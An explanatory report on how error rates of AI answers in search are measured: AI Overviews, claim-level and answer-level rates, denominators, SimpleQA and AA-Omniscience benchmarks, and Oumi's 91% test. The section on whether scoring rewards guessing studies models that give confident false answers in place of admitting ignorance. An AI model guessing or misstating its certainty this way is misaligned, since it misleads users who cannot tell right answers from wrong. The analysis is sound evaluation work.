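# Error rates of AI answers in consumer search: how they are measured and what rate is acceptable

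## AI answers in search, and how to state their error rate

AI answers in search are written by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, in reply to a query. Most come with links to web pages. Some contain false statements, and some contain statements that the linked pages do not support. An error rate measures how often this happens. Published rates for similar products differ widely, partly because the products keep changing and partly because testers count different things and divide by different totals. Readers need to know what was counted and what total it was divided by before they can judge whether a rate of 5% or 20% is high.

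### Summaries by default, assistants by choice

People get these answers from two kinds of product. An AI summary is machine-written text that a search engine shows with its results, whether or not the searcher wanted it. Google's version, the AI Overview, usually appears above the ordinary links. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* lists it as a core Search feature, which users cannot turn off, though they can select a "Web" filter after searching to see only links. An assistant is a chat product that people choose to open and question, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude.

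AI Overviews passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, 2026), and ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September. Because the counts cover different periods, they don't show which product has more users. They also reflect different behaviour, since people choose to open ChatGPT but see an AI Overview when they only meant to search. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) warn in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that many of these searchers may not realise the text is machine-written.

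Google also runs AI Mode, a chat-style search, and a follow-up question typed under an AI Overview now leads into it. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that Google had recently combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience, and that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users. AI Mode still handles only 6.8% of searches, according to October data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, reported by Goodwin (2026) in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*. A tester has to record which of the two produced an answer, because Google said when it introduced AI Mode in 2025 that they used different models and would probably return different responses and links for the same query.

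Google does not show an AI Overview for every search. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US queries through Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries worded as questions and 9.5% for the others. It was 84.3% for queries opening with "how" and 47.9% for those opening with "who". Half of the sample was about sport, as trending searches tend to be, so the 13.7% is a poor guide to Google searches in general. The gap between questions and other queries is probably more reliable.

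Google began showing AI Overviews to US users on 14 May 2024, according to TechTarget. Within days people were sharing summaries that recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza and eating one to three rocks a day. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that AI Overviews had recommended eating rocks, an idea from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

### From query to linked answer

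Those mistakes are easier to understand if you know how the answers are produced. Google's guide for website owners calls the technique retrieval-augmented generation. The system first fetches documents, and a language model then writes an answer with their text as part of its input. The guide's example query, "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", is useful for following these steps.

The search system first determines whether to show a summary. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), overviews appear where generated text adds something to ordinary results and where the company has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". They may not appear for highly sensitive subjects or breaking news. When AI Mode was an experiment, it generally returned plain web results if confidence was low. Google does not publish the thresholds.

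If a summary is to appear, the model next turns the lawn query into several related ones, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", and Google's ranking systems look for pages that match each. Google calls this query fan-out. An answer can therefore use material from searches the user never typed, which may help to explain why 29.8% of the domains cited in the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected were missing from the first page of results for the same query.

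Then a customised version of Gemini writes the text. It works alongside the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's store of facts about people, places and things. Retrieval gives the model better material, but the model still generates its sentences word by word, and this doesn't guarantee that a sentence matches the page it draws on.

An earlier version of the website guide, Google's *AI features and your website*, describes models that identify more supporting pages while generating the response, so a linked page is not necessarily the one that a sentence came from. The median overview in the 2026 sample had eight references. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, announced that more links would appear beside the relevant text, with a preview of the site when a desktop user hovers over one. Unlike a row of links under the whole answer,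 a link at the end of a bullet point implies that the page supports that particular statement, which a tester can check.

Each stage can fail. Retrieval can return a joke or a page that is four years old. The writing stage can misstate a good source, and the linking stage can attach a page that covers the right subject but doesn't contain the fact it is cited for. Assistants also produce some answers without searching. The model then relies on what it learned in training, and with no cited page to compare, a grader can test only whether the answer is true.

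Google has cited this design in defending the product. *AI Overviews*, a Google blog post written after the May 2024 launch, said that overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other language-model products might. It attributed most errors to a misread query, a misread nuance on a web page, or a shortage of good pages. This defence counts only invention from nothing as hallucination. This report uses the word more broadly, for any false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, so advice to eat rocks is a hallucination whatever its origin. The help page warns more directly that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

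### Six errors on one question

A single count of "mistakes" hides a lot of information. In an invented example, the ferry to the island of Fennay carries dogs on its open deck for £4. The fare was £3 until April. From November to February, a smaller boat runs, and it doesn't take dogs. In October, someone asks, "Can I take my dog on the Fennay ferry, and what does it cost?"

| Kind of error | Answer | Linked page | True? | Supported? |
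|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Dogs travel free." | Operator's home page, with nothing about dogs | No | No |
| True but unsupported | "A dog's ticket costs £4." | Timetable, with no fares | Yes | No |
| Contradicted by the page | "Dogs may sit in the cabin." | Operator's pet rules: open deck only | No | No, the page has the opposite |
| Outdated fact | "A dog's ticket costs £3." | Travel blog from 2024 | Not since April | Yes |
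| Misleading omission | "Dogs may travel on the open deck." | Pet rules, which include the winter ban | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong refusal | "No information found." | None, though the pet rules settle the matter | – | – |

The last two columns cover separate tests, truth and support. To judge truth, a grader compares the statement with the facts. To judge support, the grader compares it with the linked page and doesn't need to know anything about ferries. The rocks answer was false but would have passed the support test. By Google's account, a geological software company had republished the satirical piece on its website, and the overview "faithfully linked" to it as one of the few pages on the subject.

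False statements harm the traveler at the pier. Whether the cited page supports a statement matters for other reasons. A reader cannot verify a fare, even a true one, from a page that lists no fares, and a publisher may object to seeing its name beside a claim it never made.

The unsupported rate and the false rate cannot be calculated from each other. Suppose a grader examines 100 claims and finds 10 without support, of which 8 happen to be true. Of the 90 supported claims, 3 repeat an error on the page. The unsupported rate is then 10%, and the false rate is 5% because 2 unsupported claims and 3 supported ones are false. A headline that calls the 10% "wrong answers" doubles the number of false claims and omits the 3 that came from bad pages.

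Real cases are less tidy than the ferry. Xu and colleagues sorted claims from AI Overviews into five classes, all of them about support:

- *Clear* covers claims that a cited page states directly.
- *Vague* covers claims that the pages back only in looser terms. One overview put the end of the 2026 Oscars ceremony at around 10:30 p.m. The pages gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and a typical length of three and a half hours.
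- *Ambiguous* is for pages that disagree with each other, as they did over whether Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2023 or 2024.
- *Incorrect* means that a page contradicts the claim. An overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, while the source described a loop around it without entering orbit.
- *Omitted* means that no cited page addresses the claim, such as the statement that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival.

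The study counts claims labeled *Clear* or *Vague* as consistent with the sources and claims with the other three labels as inconsistent. A stricter grader might well have marked the Oscars claim inconsistent, since last year's finishing time is weak evidence for this year's. The labels are also easy to misread. *Incorrect* means that the claim contradicts the page, which could itself be wrong. A claim labeled *Omitted* may still be true, so AXS may have been selling those tickets.

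The study uses *omitted* for something in the answer that is missing from the page. The misleading omission in the table is the reverse, since the ferry answer leaves out something that the page contains. Checking an answer one sentence at a time cannot catch this, because there is no sentence to check. A grader has to know what a complete answer would include, which usually takes some expertise. To catch outdated facts, a grader needs a reference answer with a date on it.

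A refusal can be counted as wrong only when the question has a known answer. If the operator had never published a policy on dogs, "no information found" would be the best possible reply. On a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers, nearly every question has an answer, so an abstention normally counts as a missed opportunity. Wrong refusals are harder to identify on a live search page, because a missing summary may reflect low confidence, a policy on sensitive topics, or a query for which links are enough.

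### Three rates from one test

Suppose a grader, who may be a person or another model, marks the replies to N questions and finds C right, W wrong and D declined. With 1,000 questions, let 700 replies be right, 180 wrong and 120 declined. The same 180 wrong answers yield three rates:

- wrong answers per question: W / N = 180 / 1,000 = 18%
- wrong answers per attempt: W / (C + W) = 180 / 880 = 20.5%
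- wrong answers per miss: W / (W + D) = 180 / 300 = 60%, where a miss is any question that did not get a right answer

Each of these has appeared in print as a "hallucination rate".

Each rate has a legitimate use. The rate per question estimates the share of people asking who will come away with a wrong answer. The rate per attempt is the chance that an answer on the screen is wrong, which matters to someone already looking at one. The rate per miss measures how often a system that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. It is useful to developers who want to train a model to abstain, but misleading in a headline such as "wrong 60% of the time", because that figure is more than three times the actual share of people misled.

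The per-miss rate can also move in an unexpected direction. Here are three systems with the same number of wrong answers:

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Per question | Per attempt | Per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 180 | 120 | 18% | 20.5% | 60% |
| B | 800 | 180 | 20 | 18% | 18.4% | 90% |
| C | 200 | 180 | 620 | 18% | 47.4% | 22.5% |

System B is better than A because it correctly answers 100 questions that A declined and adds no errors. Yet its per-miss rate is 90%, compared with 60% for A, because it abstains less often. System C has the best per-miss rate of the three, but almost nobody would choose it as a search tool because it is right only one time in five.

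A system can bring its per-question error rate to zero by declining every question, so the rate should be reported with the share of questions answered correctly, C / N. That share is also misleading on its own. System A is 70% accurate, but this does not mean that 30% of its replies are wrong, because it may have declined some questions.

News reports often leave out the denominator of an error rate. For example, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that a Google model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" on a factual benchmark. If a model with that rate answers 45% of questions correctly, the number of wrong answers per thousand questions depends on the denominator. It is about 42 if the rate is a share of all questions, about 20 if it is a share of the questions the model attempts, and about 23 if it is a share of the questions the model doesn't answer correctly.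 The rate is impressively low in all three cases, but comparing it with another model's rate is worthless unless both use the same denominator.

The error rate of search summaries can also be stated per search, because not every search produces a summary. This rate is the share of searches with a summary multiplied by the share of summaries with an error. Summaries appeared on 13.7% of the trending queries of 2026. If one in ten summaries contained an error, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic, 1.4% of those searches would have produced a faulty summary. Among queries phrased as questions, the share would have been 6.5%. A search company can lower both percentages by showing fewer summaries, without improving the ones that remain. Whether that is an improvement for users depends on what they find instead.

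Sampling error applies to all of these. For a rate p measured on n randomly drawn questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). An 18% rate measured on 1,000 questions has a margin of about 2.4 percentage points either way. With 100 questions, the margin is 7.5 points, which is too wide to distinguish most competing products. The formula accounts only for chance, not for bias from an unrepresentative set of questions.

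### From single claims to whole answers

Unlike a short quiz answer, a search summary usually makes many statements, and some can be wrong while the rest are right. Testers therefore often split an answer into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that a grader can check one by one. For example, "Dogs travel on the open deck for £4, except in winter" contains three claims. Xu and colleagues extracted 98,020 claims from 7,491 AI Overviews, about 13 from each.

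This gives two more rates. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. If every claim has the same probability e of being wrong, and errors strike independently, an answer of n claims is free of error with probability (1 − e) multiplied by itself n times. The answer-level rate is what remains:

answer-level rate = 1 − (1 − e)^n

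If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 12 claims has a 1 − 0.98^12, or about 21.5%, chance of containing at least one error. A company could truthfully advertise that 98% of the claims in such answers are correct, while a critic could truthfully report that more than one in five answers contains an error.

The share of answers that contain an error depends largely on answer length. If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, 5.9% of three-claim answers will contain an error, compared with 39.7% of 25-claim answers. Comparing a terse summary with a chatty assistant on this measure therefore partly compares their lengths. The claim-level rate has the opposite bias because padding lowers it. An answer with one false claim among four has a claim-level error rate of 25%. Adding sixteen true but trivial claims lowers that rate to 5%, even though the false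 claim is still there.

Solving the formula for e gives the claim-level error rate needed to meet a target: e = 1 − (1 − A)^(1/n), where A is the highest acceptable answer-level rate. For 95% of twelve-claim answers to be free of errors, the claim-level rate can be no higher than about 0.43%, or one wrong claim in 234.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they can cluster. One misread page can spoil four claims in the same answer, and a system that confuses two people with the same name will get most of a biography wrong. Errors that cluster this way affect fewer answers than the formula predicts. At a 2% error rate and 12 claims per answer, 100 answers contain 24 wrong claims, which could affect as many as 24 answers or as few as 2. The share of answers with at least one error must therefore lie between 2% and 24%, and the formula's 21.5% is near the top of that range. It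 is best treated as a rough upper estimate until somebody has measured the clustering. A thousand claims from 80 answers also carry less information than a thousand independent ones, so a margin of error calculated from the number of claims will be too narrow.

Neither rate reflects how serious an error is. A wrong middle initial and a wrong dose each count as one wrong claim, and either is enough to mark the whole answer as faulty. To avoid this problem, some testers judge only whether the answer gets the main point right, which gives a lower error rate but ignores errors in the detail.

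Even in a small study, the result can depend heavily on what is counted. Rijo (2026), in *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds*, reported on a check by the firm Empirank of 182 businesses that OpenAI's system had recommended. The headline counts businesses, but the auditors also counted claims, finding 24 that were incorrect and another 479 that they could not confirm. Counting the unconfirmed claims as wrong would have raised the number of errors from 24 to 503.

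### What to ask of a published figure

To understand an error rate, a reader mostly needs to know what the testers counted, out of what total, on which questions, and who judged the answers.

Shortly after launching AI Overviews in 2024, Google reported a violation rate of less than one per 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. The figure counts breaches of Google's content policies, such as harmful or obscene material, and leaves out factual errors that break no policy. An overview can give the wrong year for a treaty, for example, without breaching any of them. Each unique query counted once, no matter how many people searched for it. The queries came from real users, a strength few outside tests can match, but Google did not describe how it looked for violations among them. Google also judged the answers itself, in a week when the press was attacking the product.

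The same post said Google's tests showed that AI Overviews were "on par with" featured snippets in accuracy, but it gave no rate for either. Featured snippets are the short extracts from a single page that Google had placed above its results for years.

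## How developers measure errors: fixed questions and samples of real use

Nobody outside Google could repeat the test behind its comparison with featured snippets, but repeatable tests exist for the language models that such products use. The usual kind is a benchmark of short factual questions, each with a single right answer, which a model has to answer without looking anything up. The 4.2% in Voss's headline came from one of these benchmarks.

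### Choosing questions that models get wrong

Later fixed-question tests followed the pattern of SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 questions, such as which US television station first broadcast the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and its writer had to link to a page that supported the answer. A second person then answered each question independently, and OpenAI dropped it if the two answers differed.

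The questions also had to be hard. For each draft question, the writer read replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. This rule greatly raises the measured error rate. Suppose a developer's model gets 400 of 10,000 questions wrong, or 4%. If the developer keeps only the 1,000 questions that at least one of several models, including its own, got wrong, all 400 failures remain and the model's error rate becomes 40%.

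A ChatGPT model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong reply is marked incorrect even if it is hedged. For example, if the reference answer is the Dutch footballer Wout Weghorst, a reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is marked incorrect. The researchers read 300 graded replies themselves and disagreed with the model's grade on two.

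The answer key also contains mistakes. To estimate how many, OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. OpenAI's researchers reviewed all 56 and found that 15 were correct answers the grader had misjudged and 13 were the third person's mistakes. The other 28 were due to faults in the benchmark, which gives the estimate of about 3%. For example, one question asked for the year in which the Pacific National Exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition had displayed it in two different years.

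Those 15 misjudged answers were only 1.6% of the correct answers but more than a quarter of the answers marked wrong, because nearly everything the third person wrote was right. As a system improves, a larger share of its measured error comes from the grader and the answer key. If a model is wrong 2% of the time and the grader rejects 1.6% of its correct answers, the measured error rate will be about 3.6%.

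In 2024 the models scored far below that. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and declined almost none. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined the rest. OpenAI's summary measure, the F-score, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The two models had similar F-scores, 38.4 and 35.0, although GPT-4o gave far more wrong answers.

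### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

For *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google later reviewed OpenAI's questions and kept fewer than a quarter. They found 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and many others that shared a source page or differed by a word or two. Removing these left 2,664. They dropped another 809 because the source websites restrict AI developers' use of their pages, then cut back over-represented topics and kinds of answer (a third of the original answers were dates). Where sources conflicted, they corrected or removed the question.

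They also changed how the grader treats numbers. OpenAI's rule required a number to match the key to its last significant figure. One model answered that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, and the original grader marked this incorrect because the key had 2,111,578. The new key gives an acceptable range for each number. On the same 1,073 questions, this change alone raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.

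The researchers then removed 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, to leave room for future improvement, and the score fell to 55.6, close to the 55.1 on the original set. The cleaned test is better, but the similarity of the scores is a coincidence. Earlier changes had raised the score, removing the easy questions lowered it, and the researchers chose how many of those to remove. An error rate on a benchmark like this can be used to rank models, but not to estimate how often people receive wrong answers.

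### Subtracting the wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the benchmark behind most of the recent figures in this section. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields that include law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. The questions are meant for specialists. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

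For that question, an answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply that admits to not knowing counts as not attempted. The model has no search tool, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Grading can be strict, and in one of the examples written for the grader, "1.5" is incorrect because the software version was 1.5.0.

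The main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. It runs from −100 to 100, and partial answers and refusals count as zero. A guess raises the score, on average, only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When the benchmark came out, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a smaller penalty for wrong answers might be fairer.

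The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the per-miss rate from the previous section with partial answers counted as misses. At the launch, GPT-5 at a high setting got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions (81% of the 61% it did not get right), which is still a high error rate.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 1.1 of its question set, removing questions that had become too easy and revising faulty ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Most of the questions are secret so that developers cannot train on them, but outsiders can run a public subset. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average. They match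 partly because the company calibrated the public subset that way, so the match is little evidence that the hidden answers are correct.

### Results in late 2026

The table combines November figures for Claude Fable 5.2 from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with October figures for the other models from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the share answered correctly minus the net score. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published numbers.

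| Model | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 4% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (max) has the same 50% hallucination rate as Opus 5.5.

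Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate in the table, yet it gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 and more right answers than any of the others. It answers all but 21 questions in 100 correctly, but it gives wrong answers to 12 of those 21, which makes its hallucination rate 57%. Gemini 4 Argon is the most cautious of the four, with two wrong answers in 100, but it fails to answer about half the questions.

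The 4.2% reported in the press is a fourth-column figure, which gives wrong answers as a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly. It corresponds to the earlier estimate of about 23 wrong answers per thousand questions. The figure applies only to Gemini 4 Carbon's medium setting, which Artificial Analysis lists at 4%, compared with 11% for the high setting. It does not measure how often Carbon would be wrong on easier or more ordinary questions.

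A model that recalls almost no facts can also have a very low hallucination rate. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models recall more facts, so MiniCPM5-1B probably got its 1% rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

The per-miss rate tends to rise when a model knows more and declines less, as with systems A and B earlier, and this affects the company's overall index of model ability. Accuracy counts for 10% of that index and the absence of hallucination for 5%. If Fable 5.2 had correctly answered one of the questions it declined, its hallucination rate would have risen enough to outweigh the gain in accuracy, and the index would have fallen very slightly.

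A score listed under one model's name can also include answers from another model. The Fable 5.2 entry carries the label "Default Fallback". When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June, this fallback could send a message to Claude Opus 4.8 instead if Anthropic's safety system had flagged it. This happened in about 8% of the tasks across Artificial Analysis's index, mostly on scientific questions.

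### Whether scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an influential explanation of why models answer when they lack the information. Part of the explanation concerns initial training, in which a model learns the distribution of a large body of text. They show that the objectives of this training would produce errors even if every training text were true. Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. When the researchers asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year.

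The other part concerns tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a false statement. A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. On 100 questions where it has a 10% chance each, guessing would produce about 10 points and about 90 false statements, while answering "I don't know" every time would score zero. Developers want their models to do well on these tests, and the argument is that this reinforces overconfidence in later training, when developers shape how a model behaves as an assistant.

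SimpleQA separates refusals from wrong answers, but its F-score still favours guessing. With C right answers and W wrong ones on N questions, the formula simplifies to:

F = 2C / (N + C + W)

If the model guesses on a question it would have declined, the denominator grows by 1 and the numerator grows by 2p on average, where p is the chance that the guess is right. Guessing therefore tends to raise the score whenever p is greater than half the current F-score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F-score of 55.6%, so a guess with a 28% chance of being right would raise its score on average, even though such a guess would be wrong 72% of the time. Wei and colleagues acknowledged a weakness of this kind in their paper and credited Kalai with pointing it out.

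GPT-4o ranked fifth on SimpleQA Verified and Claude Opus 4 seventh, even though GPT-4o gave far more wrong answers. It was wrong on about 63% of the questions and declined 3%, while Claude Opus 4 was wrong on about 16% and declined 64.5%. A developer that looked only at the ranking would have had a reason to make Claude guess more.

None of this measures how much of the problem is due to scoring. Models might keep guessing under a better score if they have no reliable signal of when they are likely to be wrong. The evidence on whether they have one is mixed but somewhat encouraging. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the percentages were consistently too high. But when they asked a model the same question 100 times, the answers it gave most often were more likely to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy.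 A model like that has a usable signal of its uncertainty, even if its stated confidence is too high, and a score that penalises errors would give developers a reason to use that signal.

However, subtracting wrong answers from the score discourages only the worst guesses. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the older version of its test. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points, so the net score did not change. A developer who considers one false answer as bad as one right answer is good would see no overall difference between the models. A searcher who can't tell right answers from wrong ones might well disagree. How heavily a wrong answer should count depends on how the product is used, so no benchmark can settle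 it.

### Starting from what users ask

Questions written to make a model fail may have little in common with the ones people type. *FACTS Parametric*, a Google benchmark of facts recalled from memory, starts from questions that reflect many users' interests. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the benchmark keeps only questions that remain difficult for models and whose answers are explicitly supported by Wikipedia. The facts must also be stable or tied to a date in the question.

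These rules are sensible for testing memory, but they exclude much of what people search for. A ferry fare or a shop's opening hours would fail the stability rule, and few such details are in Wikipedia. The difficulty filter also keeps the benchmark from reflecting real traffic, because it removes any question that every model answers correctly, however many people ask it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists the reliance on Wikipedia as a limitation and notes that Google's own model leads the benchmark Google created.

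To estimate errors in actual use, a developer needs an unfiltered sample of its own traffic. It draws prompts at random from its logs, removes personal details, and runs them through the model with and without web access. These prompts have no answer key, so a grader has to split each reply into claims and look them up. This gives an error rate per claim and per answer for each condition, and the difference between the conditions measures the effect of search on the questions people ask.

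Such a figure is closer to what a user wants to know than any score in the table above, but it is much harder to check. Only the developer has the logs, so outsiders cannot draw the sample again and have to trust the developer on several choices that can change the result substantially. Suppose that 600 prompts in a sample of 1,000 ask for a poem, a translation or a piece of code, and that 40 of the other 400 replies contain a false claim. The answer-level error rate is 4% if the developer counts all 1,000 replies and 10% if it counts only the 400. Discarding prompts about health or personal affairs for privacy may also remove some of the questions on which errors matter most.

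The grader can make mistakes too, particularly when it uses the same search engine as the model. A grader that looked up the advice to eat rocks might have found the same geological software company's page and marked the advice as true. Human checks on a random subset would help, if the developer published how often the people disagreed with the grader, along with the examples.

An outsider learns even less from a relative figure. "Half as many errors as the previous model" could mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. To use such a claim, a reader needs to know at least one of the two rates and whether both models had web access when tested.

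### The same questions with search switched on

SimpleQA Verified shows how much search can change a result. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 44% of the questions wrong. Haas and colleagues report that performance becomes nearly perfect once models can use tools, and they say the benchmark is suitable only for measuring memory. Quoting the 44% as the error rate of a Google search product would therefore be a serious mistake.

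The near-perfect score is no better as an estimate of accuracy on ordinary queries. OpenAI kept a question only if its writers found sources on at least two websites, and Google's researchers removed questions on which sources disagreed. The answers were therefore available online, and sources rarely contradicted each other. An ordinary query may contain a false assumption, concern something that changed yesterday, or have no good page that answers it, any of which can lead to the retrieval failures described earlier.

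A benchmark answer is also only a name or a number, while the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected contained about 13 claims each. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that is accurate in short answers is also accurate in long ones. Models tested on AA-Omniscience are instructed to decline when they don't know, and a search product may give its model different instructions. The search product may also use a different model from the one tested. Gemini 4 Carbon reached AI Mode on 10 November 2026, but Franzen (2026) reports in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* that the consumer release was for subscribers to Google's Ultra plans, which start at $99.99 a month in the US. Its score probably has little bearing on the summary that most people see above their results.

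For an assistant that searches only some of the time, the overall rate combines two others. If it searches for a share s of questions, with an error rate of e₁ when it searches and e₂ when it relies on memory, then:

overall rate = s × e₁ + (1 − s) × e₂

As an invented example, if an assistant searches for 80% of questions (s) and its error rate is 5% with search (e₁) and 10% without (e₂), its overall error rate is 6%. A benchmark run without tools can't measure s or e₁. It is also a poor guide to e₂, because an assistant that chooses well when to search will answer from memory mainly when the question is easy.

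What a model knows from memory still affects a search product. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs background knowledge to search efficiently, for instance to recognise an acronym in the question. A model that has confidently misunderstood a question may never look for the right page. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis of why models produce errors also covers systems that search and retrieve. So a model that scores well from memory may well make a better search product, but a tester can find out how much better only by putting queries to the product itself and grading its answers.

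## Testing a live search product: the 91 per cent figure for Google's AI Overviews

The best-known test of a live AI search product measured the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to run it and published the results in April 2026, in an article that also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi entered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of hard factual questions, into Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026. In October, when Google used its Gemini 2 model for the most complex questions, 85% of the overviews were correct. In February, after an upgrade to Gemini 3, 91% were correct.

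Over the same months, the overviews became harder to check. The share of correct answers with links that did not fully support them rose from 37% in October to 56% in February.

Much of the press coverage also repeated a claim that Google was giving tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That claim has much weaker support than the 91 per cent figure, which is a reasonable measurement of something fairly narrow.

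### How the test worked

Oumi's software opened a browser, entered each question and expanded the overview if one appeared. If none appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, several times. It took a screenshot, converted it to text and downloaded the cited pages. GPT-5 then compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer key, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited sources supported each sentence. Oumi says its model checked only this support, although some coverage, including The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), said HallOumi was used to assess accuracy.

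An overview counts as correct if it answers the question correctly, even if something else in it is false. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an overview that gave the right age at death for Dick Drago, a former baseball player, but the wrong date of death. If the question was about his age, that overview counts as correct. So the 9 per cent is the share of overviews that answered the question wrongly, and the share containing any false statement is probably higher.

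The errors the Times described came from different stages of the process. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, as Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the next day. The overview's three links led to a Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella that gave no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987.

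Google's AI Overviews can find the right page and still give the wrong answer. In response to a question about when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him among its 165 inductees, but stated that there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* recounts a similar error on a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found a suitable tourism website but named the Neuse instead of the Little River.

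The 56% is measured per answer, so a single unsupported claim was enough to count a correct overview as not fully supported. Longer overviews might therefore explain some of the rise, but Oumi's account does not give their length in either round.

HallOumi++ also received only each page's title, its address and the passage that Google's link pointed to. If the supporting sentence was elsewhere on the page, the claim failed, although a person who opened the page might have found it. On this test, 67% of individual claims had support. Xu and colleagues gave their grader the full text of most cited pages and found support for 89% of claims, though on different queries.

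Oumi calls an overview "trustworthy" if it is correct and its sources support every claim. In February, 39% of overviews met that standard, about 52% were correct but not fully supported, and about 9% were wrong. The October figures imply that about 54% met the standard then (85% were correct, and 63% of those were fully supported), so the trustworthy share fell even though accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

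### How many overviews were behind the figure

With 4,326 answers and an error rate of 9%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 4,326), or about 0.9 percentage points either way. For October's 15% error rate, it is about 1.1 points. The six-point rise in accuracy is far more than chance would produce.

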